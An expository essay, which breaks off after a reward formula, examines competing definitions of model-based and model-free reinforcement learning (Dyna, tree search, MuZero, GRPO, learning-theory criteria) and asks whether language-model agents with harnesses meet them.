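# Definitions of model-based reinforcement learning and whether language-model agents meet them

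## Basic terms and the agent to be classified

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers divide its methods, and often the resulting systems, into model-based and model-free. Roughly, a model-based system can predict what its actions will do, while a model-free system has only learned which actions tend to lead to reward. The division is hard to apply to a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text) issues commands to a computer and receives the results. Developers train such agents by methods that textbooks classify as model-free, but the agents also write sentences that look like predictions of what a command would do. Several arguments about the risk of such agents rest on the assumption that the system predicts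 consequences and uses those predictions to choose its actions, so it matters what "model-based" means and whether these agents meet the definition.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A delivery robot stands in a lobby with a parcel for an office upstairs. It can take the lift or the stairs. The lift reaches the office four times in five; otherwise it jams between floors and the delivery fails. The stairs always work but take longer, and lead first to a landing, then to the office. A delivery by lift earns 10 points, a delivery by stairs 6, and a failed delivery nothing.

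The lobby, the landing, the office and the jammed lift are the *states* of this problem. *Part 1* of OpenAI's Spinning Up course defines a state as a complete description of the world and an *observation* as a partial description that may omit something, such as the condition of the lift's motor. Taking the lift and taking the stairs are *actions*. The points are *reward*, and their sum over one run, or episode, is the *return*.

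The environment's *transition function*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current state. Here $P(\text{office} \mid \text{lobby}, \text{lift}) = 0.8$, which is a fact about the building regardless of what the robot has learned. A *transition model* is the agent's own approximation of the transition function, which it may learn or receive from a programmer. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, maps what the agent has observed to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the agent receives only observations instead of the state itself, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

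A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a coin, the lift is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, the stairs are worth 6, and the lobby is worth their average, 7. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state, so the lift has an advantage of $+1$ and the stairs $-1$. Training that increases the probability of actions with positive advantage would make this robot choose the lift more often. The value alone does not show why the lift is worth 8, because a lift that never jammed and gave 8 points would have the same value.

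### Model-based and model-free

The robot can get the figure of 8 by riding the lift many times and averaging the points. It can also estimate the 0.8 and the rewards separately and multiply them. This is the usual contrast between model-free and model-based methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), a model-free method learns "a controller without learning a model", whereas a model-based method learns a model and derives the controller from it. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the next chapter of the same course, bases the distinction on whether the agent has or learns a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland and colleagues, 2020) describes model-based methods as integrating planning with learning. A model lets an agent look ahead and often learn from fewer trials. The main danger, according to OpenAI,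 is that the agent exploits errors in a learned model, so that it does well in the model and badly in the real environment.

These mostly describe training algorithms, but people use the same two words for other things. They may mean the robot's architecture, and whether its network has a part that outputs the next state. They may mean stored information, and whether an engineer could recover the 0.8 from anywhere in the robot's memory. Some writers mean a computation, and whether the robot works through both routes while it stands in the lobby. Others mean behaviour, and whether the robot turns to the stairs as soon as it is told that the lift is out of order.

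An agent can be model-free by its training and model-based by its architecture. OpenAI describes agents of this kind, whose designers embed a planning routine in the policy and then train the policy's output with a standard model-free algorithm. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. A robot could learn entirely from runs that a learned model simulates, then act from a fixed table of responses after the model is deleted.

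Even people who classify only algorithms use different criteria. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model would. With a thousand states and ten actions, a complete table of transition probabilities has ten million entries and a table of action values has ten thousand, so the test gives a clear answer. It is much less clear how to apply the test to a network with billions of weights, which has no table to count. The definition that requires an identifiable transition model is similarly hard to apply to such networks, because it depends on what counts as identifiable.

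### How a language-model agent is made

Developers first pretrain a network, adjusting it to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They don't reward it for completing tasks at this stage. But the text includes manuals, terminal sessions and complaints about slow software, so the network has been trained on many descriptions of what commands do before it issues one. Developers usually then train it on example answers.

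The next stage is reinforcement learning on task success. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this stage from earlier reinforcement learning on language models because this training treats the model as a policy in a sequential decision process. The reward is typically sparse. For example, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains a tool-calling agent using only the final reward of each episode.

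The model needs ordinary code around it to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, calls external tools and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) formalizes this cycle. The model receives a goal and a first observation. It generates *reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, and then an action that depends on the goal, the observation and that text. The environment executes the action and returns the next observation.

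Suppose an agent built this way is told to free space on a server whose disk is almost full. Its first command lists the largest directories. The output shows several months of old logs and a build cache, which holds intermediate files so that the next build of the software doesn't have to start from scratch. The agent writes in its reasoning text that it could delete the cache directory, but that the next build would then take an hour, and it chooses the logs instead. Its next command compresses the old logs and leaves the cache in place.

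An observer can see the agent's text, its commands and the server's output. Because the agent never deleted the cache, the episode did not test the predicted hour of build time. The transcript also does not show whether the sentence about the build influenced the agent's choice or merely accompanied it, which bears on whether such reasoning text amounts to planning.

### Training on task success

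*Policy-gradient training* adjusts a policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable, without using a transition model. A common version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method it modified, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the value function, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it. For each task the current policy makes a group of $G$ attempts, each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of the attempt is

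$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Let a model make four attempts at a disk-clearing task during training. An automatic check at the end gives 1 if enough space is free and 0 if not, which is the kind of binary reward that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) assumes in its account of GRPO. The rewards come out as 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the average squared distance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore

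$$\frac{1 - 0.5}{0.5} = +1, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.5}{0.5} = -1, \qquad -1, \qquad +1.$$

Every token in an attempt, including the reasoning text, receives that attempt's advantage. Training therefore makes the tokens of the first and fourth attempts more probable and those of the second and third less probable. A false remark in a successful attempt gets the same weight as the command that freed the space, and only averaging over many attempts can distinguish the two.

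The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The calculation above divides the summed squares by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do when they estimate a spread from a sample, would give advantages of about $\pm 0.87$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts agree. For example, if only one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage rises to about 1.73. If all four agree, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the advantage signal. A variant named Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which would make the four advantages in the calculation above $+0.5$, $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and $+0.5$.

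In the original experiment, Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 attempts at each, and a learned scoring model to assign rewards. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. None of these parts predicts a next state. The value network in PPO doesn't either, because it estimates future reward, and a value can contain very little information about transitions, as with the robot's value of 8.

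### Why the transition probabilities drop out

The claim that this training uses no transition model has a short proof, which OpenAI's *Part 3* sets out step by step. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the network and $\tau$ for one whole episode of states and actions. The probability of the episode is the probability of its starting state, $\rho_0(s_0)$, times an alternating product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

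$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The trainer wants to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$, which is the sum of $P(\tau \mid \theta)\,R(\tau)$ over all possible episodes, where $R(\tau)$ is the return. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which to change the weights. From calculus, $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and therefore

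$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta) \,\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\tau \mid \theta) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the middle term contains $\theta$. Changing the robot's weights does nothing to the lift's motor, so the gradients of the starting-state term and the transition term are zero, and what remains is

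$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big].$$

This is the REINFORCE formula, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, trace to Williams in 1992. The transition probabilities still affect the expectation because they determine which episodes occur. But the trainer can estimate the expectation without knowing them, by letting the agent act and averaging over the resulting episodes. A robot that takes the lift a hundred times will make about eighty deliveries, so the 0.8 enters the estimate through the frequency of deliveries.

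GRPO replaces $R(\tau)$ with an advantage, which uses the group's mean reward as a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that is independent of the sampled attempt does not change the expected gradient and can make the estimate less noisy. The group mean is not independent, because it includes the attempt's own reward, but Han and Hu show that subtracting the plain group mean only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or three quarters for a group of four, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

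The disk-space agent is therefore model-free by its training algorithm. The proof concerns what the trainer has to supply and doesn't limit what the weights can learn to encode. If a network earns more reward when it encodes information about what commands do, the gradient will strengthen whatever encodes that information, just as it strengthens anything else that precedes reward.

### Token level and environment level

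We have to define the agent's states and actions before we can ask whether it has a transition model, and the literature has two standard definitions of them.

At the *token level* each token is an action that extends the text. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the state as all the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the one joined to the other:

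$$f(s, a) = s \mid a,$$

where the bar stands for concatenation. If the text so far ends in "the next build would take an" and the next token is "hour", the next state is the same text with "hour" at the end. There is nothing to estimate here. A programmer could write the whole transition function in a line of code, and any search over possible continuations has a perfect transition model free of charge. What that model predicts, though, is text. It contains nothing about disks. Rafailov and colleagues also discuss a coarser description, in which the complete response is a single action that earns a single reward. Under that description no next state exists to be modelled.

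At the *environment level*, each command or message is an action that changes the outside world. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) compares the two levels. In its agentic case, the action is the model's complete response in one turn, and the transition depends on factors such as how a tool executes or what a web page contains at that moment. The agent does not see the full state. In the formulation of *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), it chooses each action based on its history, the record of everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. For the disk-space agent, the state includes every file on the server, every running process and the time of the next build, while the history contains only a few lines of terminal output.

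Token-level and environment-level transitions differ in what the agent has to learn, even when both are deterministic. Many papers describe token-level transitions as deterministic and environment-level transitions as random, which is often true but not relevant to the present question. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) observes that transitions remain deterministic when a tool introduces no randomness. For example, compressing a fixed set of log files is almost entirely deterministic, but the agent cannot tell from its command alone how much space the operation will free. That depends on what the logs contain and whether a process is still writing to them.

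The two descriptions fit together, because a command is a string of tokens. *AgentRL* (2025) makes the link explicit. If the command $a_t$ consists of tokens $y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,L}$ and $c_t$ is the text in front of the model, then

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid c_t, y_{t,1}, \dots, y_{t,k-1}).$$

Raising the probabilities of the tokens in "compress the old logs" is therefore the same as raising the probability of that action on the server. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs, for any problem whose actions are whole utterances, an equivalent problem whose actions are tokens, in which the same policy has the same value. The choice between these versions is partly an engineering decision. *Agent-R1* (2025) lists the open-source training frameworks veRL and slime as token-level, but itself treats each round of interaction as one step.

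Within one response, the next state is always the old text plus the token the model has just produced. After the token that completes a command, the harness runs the command and appends whatever the server returns, which can't be predicted by concatenation alone. All of the agent's uncertainty about the server enters at these points.

The remark that the next build would take an hour can therefore be read in two ways. At the token level, it is a short sequence of actions that only lengthen the text. At the environment level, it is a claim about how the server would behave after a command that the agent never issued. Whether the agent has a transition model is a trivial question at the token level, because each action just appends a token to the text, but an open question at the environment level.

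## Model-based as having an explicit transition model

Under the explicit-model definition, an agent is model-based if it has an identifiable transition model that is used to choose actions or to train the agent. An engineer should be able to point to the part that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction, and to the line of code that calls it. Textbook and survey definitions start from this idea but differ in what else they require.

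### Textbook and survey definitions

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to an action. Given the current state and an action, the model returns a predicted next state and reward. A *distribution model* returns all the possible outcomes with their probabilities, while a *sample model* returns one outcome, drawn according to those probabilities. For the delivery robot's lift, a distribution model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "office" and 0.2 to "jammed", and a sample model returns "office" about four times in five.

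The same chapter defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. This definition does not restrict when the computation happens, so planning can take place long before the agent has to act. According to *Models and Planning*, a set of notes on the 2018 edition of the book, model-based methods rely mainly on planning and model-free methods mainly on learning, so the difference is partly one of degree.

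Read literally, "anything an agent can use" covers a language model that could predict the effect of a command if asked, even if nobody ever asks. The definition of planning is narrower because it requires some process to take the model as its input.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* defines a model as *reversible access* to the environment's dynamics, whether the agent learned it or a programmer supplied it. With a model, the robot can return to the lobby as often as it likes and try the actions in any order. In the real building, it has to continue from wherever its last action put it, so once the lift has jammed, it cannot go back to find out how the stairs would have turned out.

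The survey also requires a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm to store a *global solution*, in addition to using a model. A global solution is a policy or value function for the entire state space. Pure planning methods compute only a local solution, for the states around the present one, and then discard it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, meets both conditions, since it receives the rules of the game as its model and learns a policy and a value function. Dynamic programming, which computes values by sweeping through the states of a known model, technically meets them too. Embed2Control, a method from 2015, learns a model and plans over it but stores no global solution, so the survey classifies it as "planning over a learned model".

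A robot that had learned the layout of the whole building and worked out each delivery from scratch would therefore not be doing model-based reinforcement learning. Excluding it is reasonable for marking out a field of algorithms, because the survey defines reinforcement learning itself by the stored global solution. It is less helpful for identifying agents that choose by predicting consequences, since this robot does so on every trip. For classifying agents, it makes more sense to keep the condition about the model and drop the one about the stored solution.

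### Dyna: a model used in training

Sutton, in the 1990 paper that presented the Dyna architecture, described it as learning a world model online while using approximations to dynamic programming to learn and plan. The simplest version in the textbook chapter is Dyna-Q. It keeps a table of action values $Q(s,a)$ and a second table, the model. After each real step, from state $s$ through action $a$ to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it first updates the value of that action:

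$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This update alone is Q-learning, a standard model-free method. Dyna-Q then writes $r$ and $s'$ into the model's entry for $(s,a)$. Finally, it repeats a planning step $n$ times. In each repetition, it picks a state and action at random from those already experienced, looks up the recorded reward and next state, and applies the same formula to them as if the event had just happened.

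Let all values start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. The robot takes the stairs, reaches the landing and earns nothing. The landing is worth 0 so far, so $Q(\text{lobby}, \text{stairs})$ stays at 0. The robot climbs on to the office and earns 6, which raises $Q(\text{landing}, \text{climb})$ to $0 + 0.5\,(6 - 0) = 3$. Without a model, the value of the stairs in the lobby would stay at 0 until the robot took them again. With a model, a planning step can draw the pair (lobby, stairs), find "landing, reward 0" in the table and compute

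$$0 + 0.5\,(0 + 3 - 0) = 1.5.$$

The robot has not moved, yet its estimate has improved. Further planning steps bring both values towards 6.

In the chapter's example of a small maze with 47 states and four actions, an agent without planning steps needed about 25 episodes to come close to optimal performance. With five planning steps after each real step, it needed about five episodes, and with fifty, it needed three.

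The model that produces these gains can be quite poor. This version of Dyna-Q assumes a deterministic environment and records only the latest outcome, so after a successful ride its model predicts that the lift always works, and after a jam that it never does. A better table would count outcomes, as the survey's basic estimator does:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'} n(s,a,s')},$$

where $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ has led to $s'$. After a hundred rides with eighty arrivals it gives 0.8. But counting does not help when the environment changes somewhere the agent no longer goes. In another of the chapter's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and two of the three Dyna agents in the experiment never found it. Their models contained no shortcut, so more planning only made them less likely to look for one. These agents are model-based all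 the same, because neither the textbook nor the survey sets a standard of accuracy.

Dyna-Q usually chooses the action with the highest value in its $Q$ table and occasionally chooses a random one, as an ordinary Q-learning agent does. It does not use its model when choosing an action.

### Tree search: a model used at the moment of choice

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes Dyna as a classic method of *background planning*, in which the agent uses the model to update a policy. The paper contrasts this with *decision-time planning*, in which the agent uses the model to select its current action.

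A decision-time planner can build the whole tree of possibilities for a problem as small as the delivery. It follows each route to its possible ends, works back from the points there to get values of 8 for the lift and 6 for the stairs, and takes the lift. If it has to make another delivery, it can build the tree again.

Larger problems have too many branches to search in full, so Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and its successor MuZero use, grows only part of the tree. Each simulation starts at the present state and follows promising actions until it reaches one it has not tried from that state. The search calls the model to get the reward and next state, adds that state to the tree, and estimates its value with a learned value function. It then passes the estimate back up the path, updating each action's average return $Q$ and visit count $N$. After a fixed number of simulations,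 the agent draws its real action from a distribution that favours the most visited actions at the root.

In deciding which branch to follow from a state $z$, the search balances the returns so far against the need to try other actions. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give MuZero's rule, which is to follow the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$

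The term $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the *policy prior*, the probability that a learned policy network gives to the action before any search. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 unless the search is very large. Suppose a lift delivery counts as 1 instead of 10, so that the lift is worth 0.8 and the stairs 0.6, and the search has tried the lift three times and the stairs once. If the prior gives each route 0.5, the lift scores $0.8 + 1.25 \times 0.5 \times 2/4 \approx 1.11$ and the stairs score $0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.5 \times 2/2 \approx 1.23$, so the next simulation tries the stairs. If the prior instead gives the lift 0.9 and the stairs 0.1, the lift scores about 1.36 and the stairs about 0.73, so the next simulation tries the lift again. A strong prior can therefore keep the search almost entirely away from an action, whatever the model would have predicted about it.

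The explicit-model definition accepts a model used for either learning or acting, so it includes Dyna, the survey's example of model-based reinforcement learning with a learned model. Some people would like to reserve "model-based" for agents that plan at decision time. That would exclude Dyna, but the distinction matters in practice. According to Hamrick and colleagues, decision-time methods often adapt quickly to new situations, whereas background methods share the drawbacks of model-free ones, such as brittleness in situations unlike those in training. If the term is supposed to indicate how an agent will behave, Dyna-Q seems to belong with the model-free methods. Under the explicit-model definition, we can't infer from the label what an agent computes when it acts, and arguments about deceptive or power-seeking agents usually depend on that.

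### Two definitions from learning theory

Theorists need a sharper boundary to prove what model-free algorithms can or cannot do. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, concede that a hard and fast rule is difficult to state. Their intuition is that model-based algorithms generally retain some information about transitions, while model-free ones keep only information about values. They instead adopt a definition that they call "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". A learning algorithm is model-free if its memory use is always $o(S^2A)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. This means that its memory becomes a vanishing fraction of $S^2A$ as the problem grows.

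With 20 states and 5 actions, a table of action values has $20 \times 5 = 100$ entries, and a table of transition probabilities has $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$. The first table is a twentieth the size of the second, and this fraction shrinks as the number of states grows, so an algorithm that stores only action values meets the definition. The definition suited what Strehl and his co-authors wanted to prove, which was that their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, behaves near-optimally on all but roughly $SA$ time steps. The best earlier guarantees were for algorithms that built a model, and they allowed roughly $S^2A$ exceptions. Learning to act well can therefore take much less experience than learning all the transition probabilities.

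The definition classifies some agents oddly. The model in Dyna-Q stores one next state and one reward for each state-action pair, or 200 numbers in the example. The 100 action values bring the total to 300, and the total grows in proportion to $SA$. Dyna-Q would therefore count as model-free, even though its pseudocode contains a table named "Model". The definition compares an algorithm's memory with the size of a complete table of probabilities, but a model of a deterministic environment can be far smaller than that.

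The state of the disk-space agent's server includes everything on its disk. A thousand bits have $2^{1000}$ possible settings, or about $10^{301}$, and a real disk has trillions of bits. No computer could hold $S^2A$ numbers for such a problem, so any agent that somebody could build for it would be model-free by this definition, even one that had a perfect copy of the server to experiment on.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, make a related complaint: the memory definition is specialized to tables and gives little insight into algorithms that use function approximation, as neural networks do. Their own definition concerns the information that reaches the algorithm. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a set of functions that each assign a number to an observation $x$ and an action $a$. These could be candidate value functions, candidate policies or both.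 An algorithm is model-free using $\mathcal{G}$ if it accesses each observation only through the list

$$\Phi_{\mathcal{G}}(x) = \big[\,g(x,a)\,\big]_{g \in \mathcal{G},\; a \in \mathcal{A}}.$$

Suppose the robot's observation is a photograph of the lobby, $\mathcal{G}$ contains three candidate value functions, and there are two actions. The algorithm then receives six numbers in place of the photograph. If two photographs produce the same six numbers, the algorithm cannot tell them apart, and it cannot learn to predict what the next photograph will look like. Q-learning fits this description, and so do policy-gradient methods, for which $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of policies that the trainer is searching.

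Sun and colleagues use this definition to prove that model-free algorithms can need exponentially more episodes than model-based ones. They construct a family of environments, each lasting $H$ steps, in which a model-based algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after a number of episodes that is polynomial in $H$. A model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than $2^H$ episodes will, in at least one of these environments and with probability at least one third, return a policy whose value is more than 0.5 below the best, on a scale where total reward is at most 1. For $H = 30$, $2^H$ is about a billion. The proof assumes that the model-based algorithm starts with a class of models that includes the true one, which is a stronger assumption than starting with a class of value functions that includes the right one. It also limits the model-free algorithm to the value functions and policies derived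 from those models, because a more expressive $\mathcal{G}$ can reveal the state and invalidate the lower bound.

This last condition makes the definition hard to apply to a large network. Sun and colleagues show that for a small table, where $\mathcal{G}$ contains all possible value functions, the list identifies the state completely and the definition restricts nothing. A language model with billions of weights probably comes close to this. For almost any two different texts, some setting of the weights would give them different continuations, so the outputs of all the settings together would identify the text. The definition also concerns what an algorithm can access while it learns, not what the resulting network contains. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete even for ordinary algorithms, because some model-free methods that approximate the distribution of states and actions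 fall outside it.

### Experience replay

Neither formal definition gives a workable test, so we have to go back to looking for a model, and it isn't always obvious what counts as one. For example, many model-free algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions in the form (state, action, reward, next state). During training, the algorithm draws old transitions at random and learns from them again.

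Replay is almost the same operation as Dyna-Q's planning step. Dyna-Q draws a state and action it has experienced, looks up what followed, and applies the Q-learning formula. Replay draws the whole record at once and can apply the same formula. In a deterministic environment the resulting updates are identical. In a random environment they are similar. If the robot's buffer holds a hundred lift rides, eighty of which reached the office, a random draw from them returns "office" with probability 0.8, just as a sample model built from the counts would. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* says replay buffers can be regarded as non-parametric versions of tabular transition models and calls the line between them thin, citing 2019 work by van Hasselt and co-authors.

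Like a replay buffer, the model in Dyna-Q can't predict the outcome of an action the agent has never tried, so the algorithm samples only state-action pairs it has already experienced. A neural network that predicts next states can make such predictions, though they are sometimes wrong. This difference matters in practice because the value of a real state may then be updated from a fictional next state, which never happens with a replay buffer. According to He and colleagues, van Hasselt and co-authors recommend running a learned model backwards, from a state to its possible predecessors, because updating the value of a fictional state can do less harm than updating the value of a real state from a fictional one.

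The most useful distinction is probably how the algorithm uses the store. The store works as a transition model if the algorithm can pick a state and action and look up what follows, but it is a set of training examples if the algorithm only draws complete records in whatever proportions they occur. By this test, ordinary replay is model-free, though the programmer could turn the same buffer into a model by indexing it by state and action. The disk-space agent doesn't raise this difficulty if its training uses fresh attempts by the current policy and discards them afterwards.

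### MuZero's model

DeepMind's MuZero is a harder case because its model does not predict observations. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without using the games' rules as a simulator in its search. It learns three functions. The first encodes observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. Tree search calls the dynamics function whenever it adds a state to the tree.

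During training, the algorithm runs the dynamics function forward through the actions of a real episode and compares its outputs with three targets at each step: the reward that the environment gave, an estimate of the return from that point, and the distribution of actions that tree search produced. It never compares the hidden state with the next observation. In the delivery problem, such a model could represent the lift as one that never jams and always gives 8 points, because this has the same value as the real lift. The goal is *value equivalence*, which means that the model gives the same value calculations as the true environment for some set of policies, even if it leaves out everything else.

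MuZero's dynamics function is easy to identify, and the search clearly uses it, but it is doubtful whether the function is a model of transitions. The survey discusses value-equivalent models as *implicit* model-based reinforcement learning. Jinke He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model does even the job it was trained to do. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the environment would actually give.

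For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were very accurate over short horizons and became steadily worse up to 10 steps (5 in Breakout), the longest horizon used in training. The researchers also enumerated every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents followed later, so an early model could not reliably show which policies were better.

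Next, He and colleagues removed the policy prior from the search, so that it explored all actions evenly, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. This "free search" worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true environment as the model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning outperformed the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The prior apparently helped partly by keeping the search on familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. They speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful representation of values and policies.

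The three environments are fairly simple, and the free-search test withheld a value network that MuZero normally has. Training the model without reconstructing observations may also matter less than one would expect. When Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that did reconstruct them, its model was slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change qualitatively. MuZero is still model-based under the explicit-model definition, for the same reason as a Dyna agent whose model does not include the shortcut. But the argument that a model-based agent will discover effective strategies unlike anything in its training depends on its model being accurate for unfamiliar actions, and these experiments show that an agent can be very successful without such a model.

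### MuZero without search

Hamrick and colleagues measured what search contributes during training separately from what it contributes afterwards. They ran variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated physical control problems. They scaled the scores so that an untrained, randomly initialized policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. The table gives medians across the tasks.

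| Use of tree search | Score |
|---|---|
| None; the model looks only one step ahead, to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Chooses actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computes targets for the policy during training | 68.5% |
| Both of these during training, but no search at test time | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and chooses actions at test time | 100% |

An agent that searched only in training thus kept about nine tenths of the full system's score. In a separate comparison that did not include Go, the full system scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that did not search at test time. Search at test time helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but it helped little in most of the other tasks.

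An agent from the fourth row encodes what it observes, computes the action probabilities and acts. An engineer could delete the dynamics function before deployment without changing the agent's moves. The agent is still model-based under the explicit-model definition, because its training used the model tens or hundreds of times per decision. It would be model-free under a definition that required the agent to use the model when making decisions. If a purely model-free algorithm produced the same policy weights, the explicit-model definition would give two identical agents different labels. This is acceptable for a term that describes how engineers build agents, but a prediction about what a deployed agent will do cannot depend on a label that differs between agents with identical behaviour.

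### Language-model agents

The disk-space agent's harness sends the history to the network, receives a command and runs it. No call in this loop predicts the next state from a state and a command. GRPO, which compares the rewards of complete attempts, contains no such call either. The agent is therefore model-free under the explicit-model definition. Its network may well contain information about what commands do, and its remark that the next build would take an hour may be a real prediction, but no component is dedicated to making such predictions for the rest of the system to use.

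A few lines of code in the harness would reverse this classification. Suppose the harness prompts the network for three candidate commands: compress the old logs, delete the build cache, or remove unused packages. For each candidate, it makes a new call with the history and the command, and requests a description of the server afterwards. In one description, the disk has enough space but the next build takes an hour. A last call scores the three descriptions against the task, and the harness runs the command with the highest score. The simulation call now takes a state (or at least the history that stands in for it) and an action, and returns a predicted next state. The harness can query any candidate in any order without acting on the server, which the survey calls reversible access.

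WebDreamer, an agent that operates websites, has this kind of structure: it uses a language model to simulate each candidate action before choosing one. This is particularly useful on the web, where a real click may submit an order or send a message, and going back a page does not undo it. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes WebDreamer and a related system, WebEvolver, as constructing explicit world models. The paper concludes that simulation improves deliberation but can add computation and create a mismatch between the simulator and the policy.

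Under the explicit-model definition, an agent is model-based if it makes a call that simulates the proposed commands and its choice of action depends on the result. This holds even if the same weights propose the commands and simulate them. One could object that such an agent has no separate model, only a policy prompted in a second way. But a developer could send the simulation calls to a copy of the weights on another computer, which would make the model literally separate without changing the system's outputs. A network can therefore be part of a model-free agent in one harness and a model-based agent in another, so the classification applies to the network and harness together.

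*Internalizing the Future* itself proposes a method closer to the boundary. The method trains a single language model to write a short forecast before each action. The forecast summarizes what is likely to happen and gives an estimated percentage chance that the current plan will succeed. The model then writes its reasoning and its action with the forecast in its context. The agent uses no separate simulator and makes no extra calls.

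Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that teaching the format alone did not work. After supervised training and reinforcement learning on examples with forecasts, the model wrote text that looked like foresight but was poorly grounded or misleading. They call this the *format-capability gap*. Their remedy starts earlier, with a large body of recorded agent runs into which they insert summaries of what actually happened next. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the forecast earns its own reward. One part of it depends on whether keywords from the forecast turn up in the rest of the run. Another part scores the stated chance of success $q$ against the outcome $I$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

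$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2.$$

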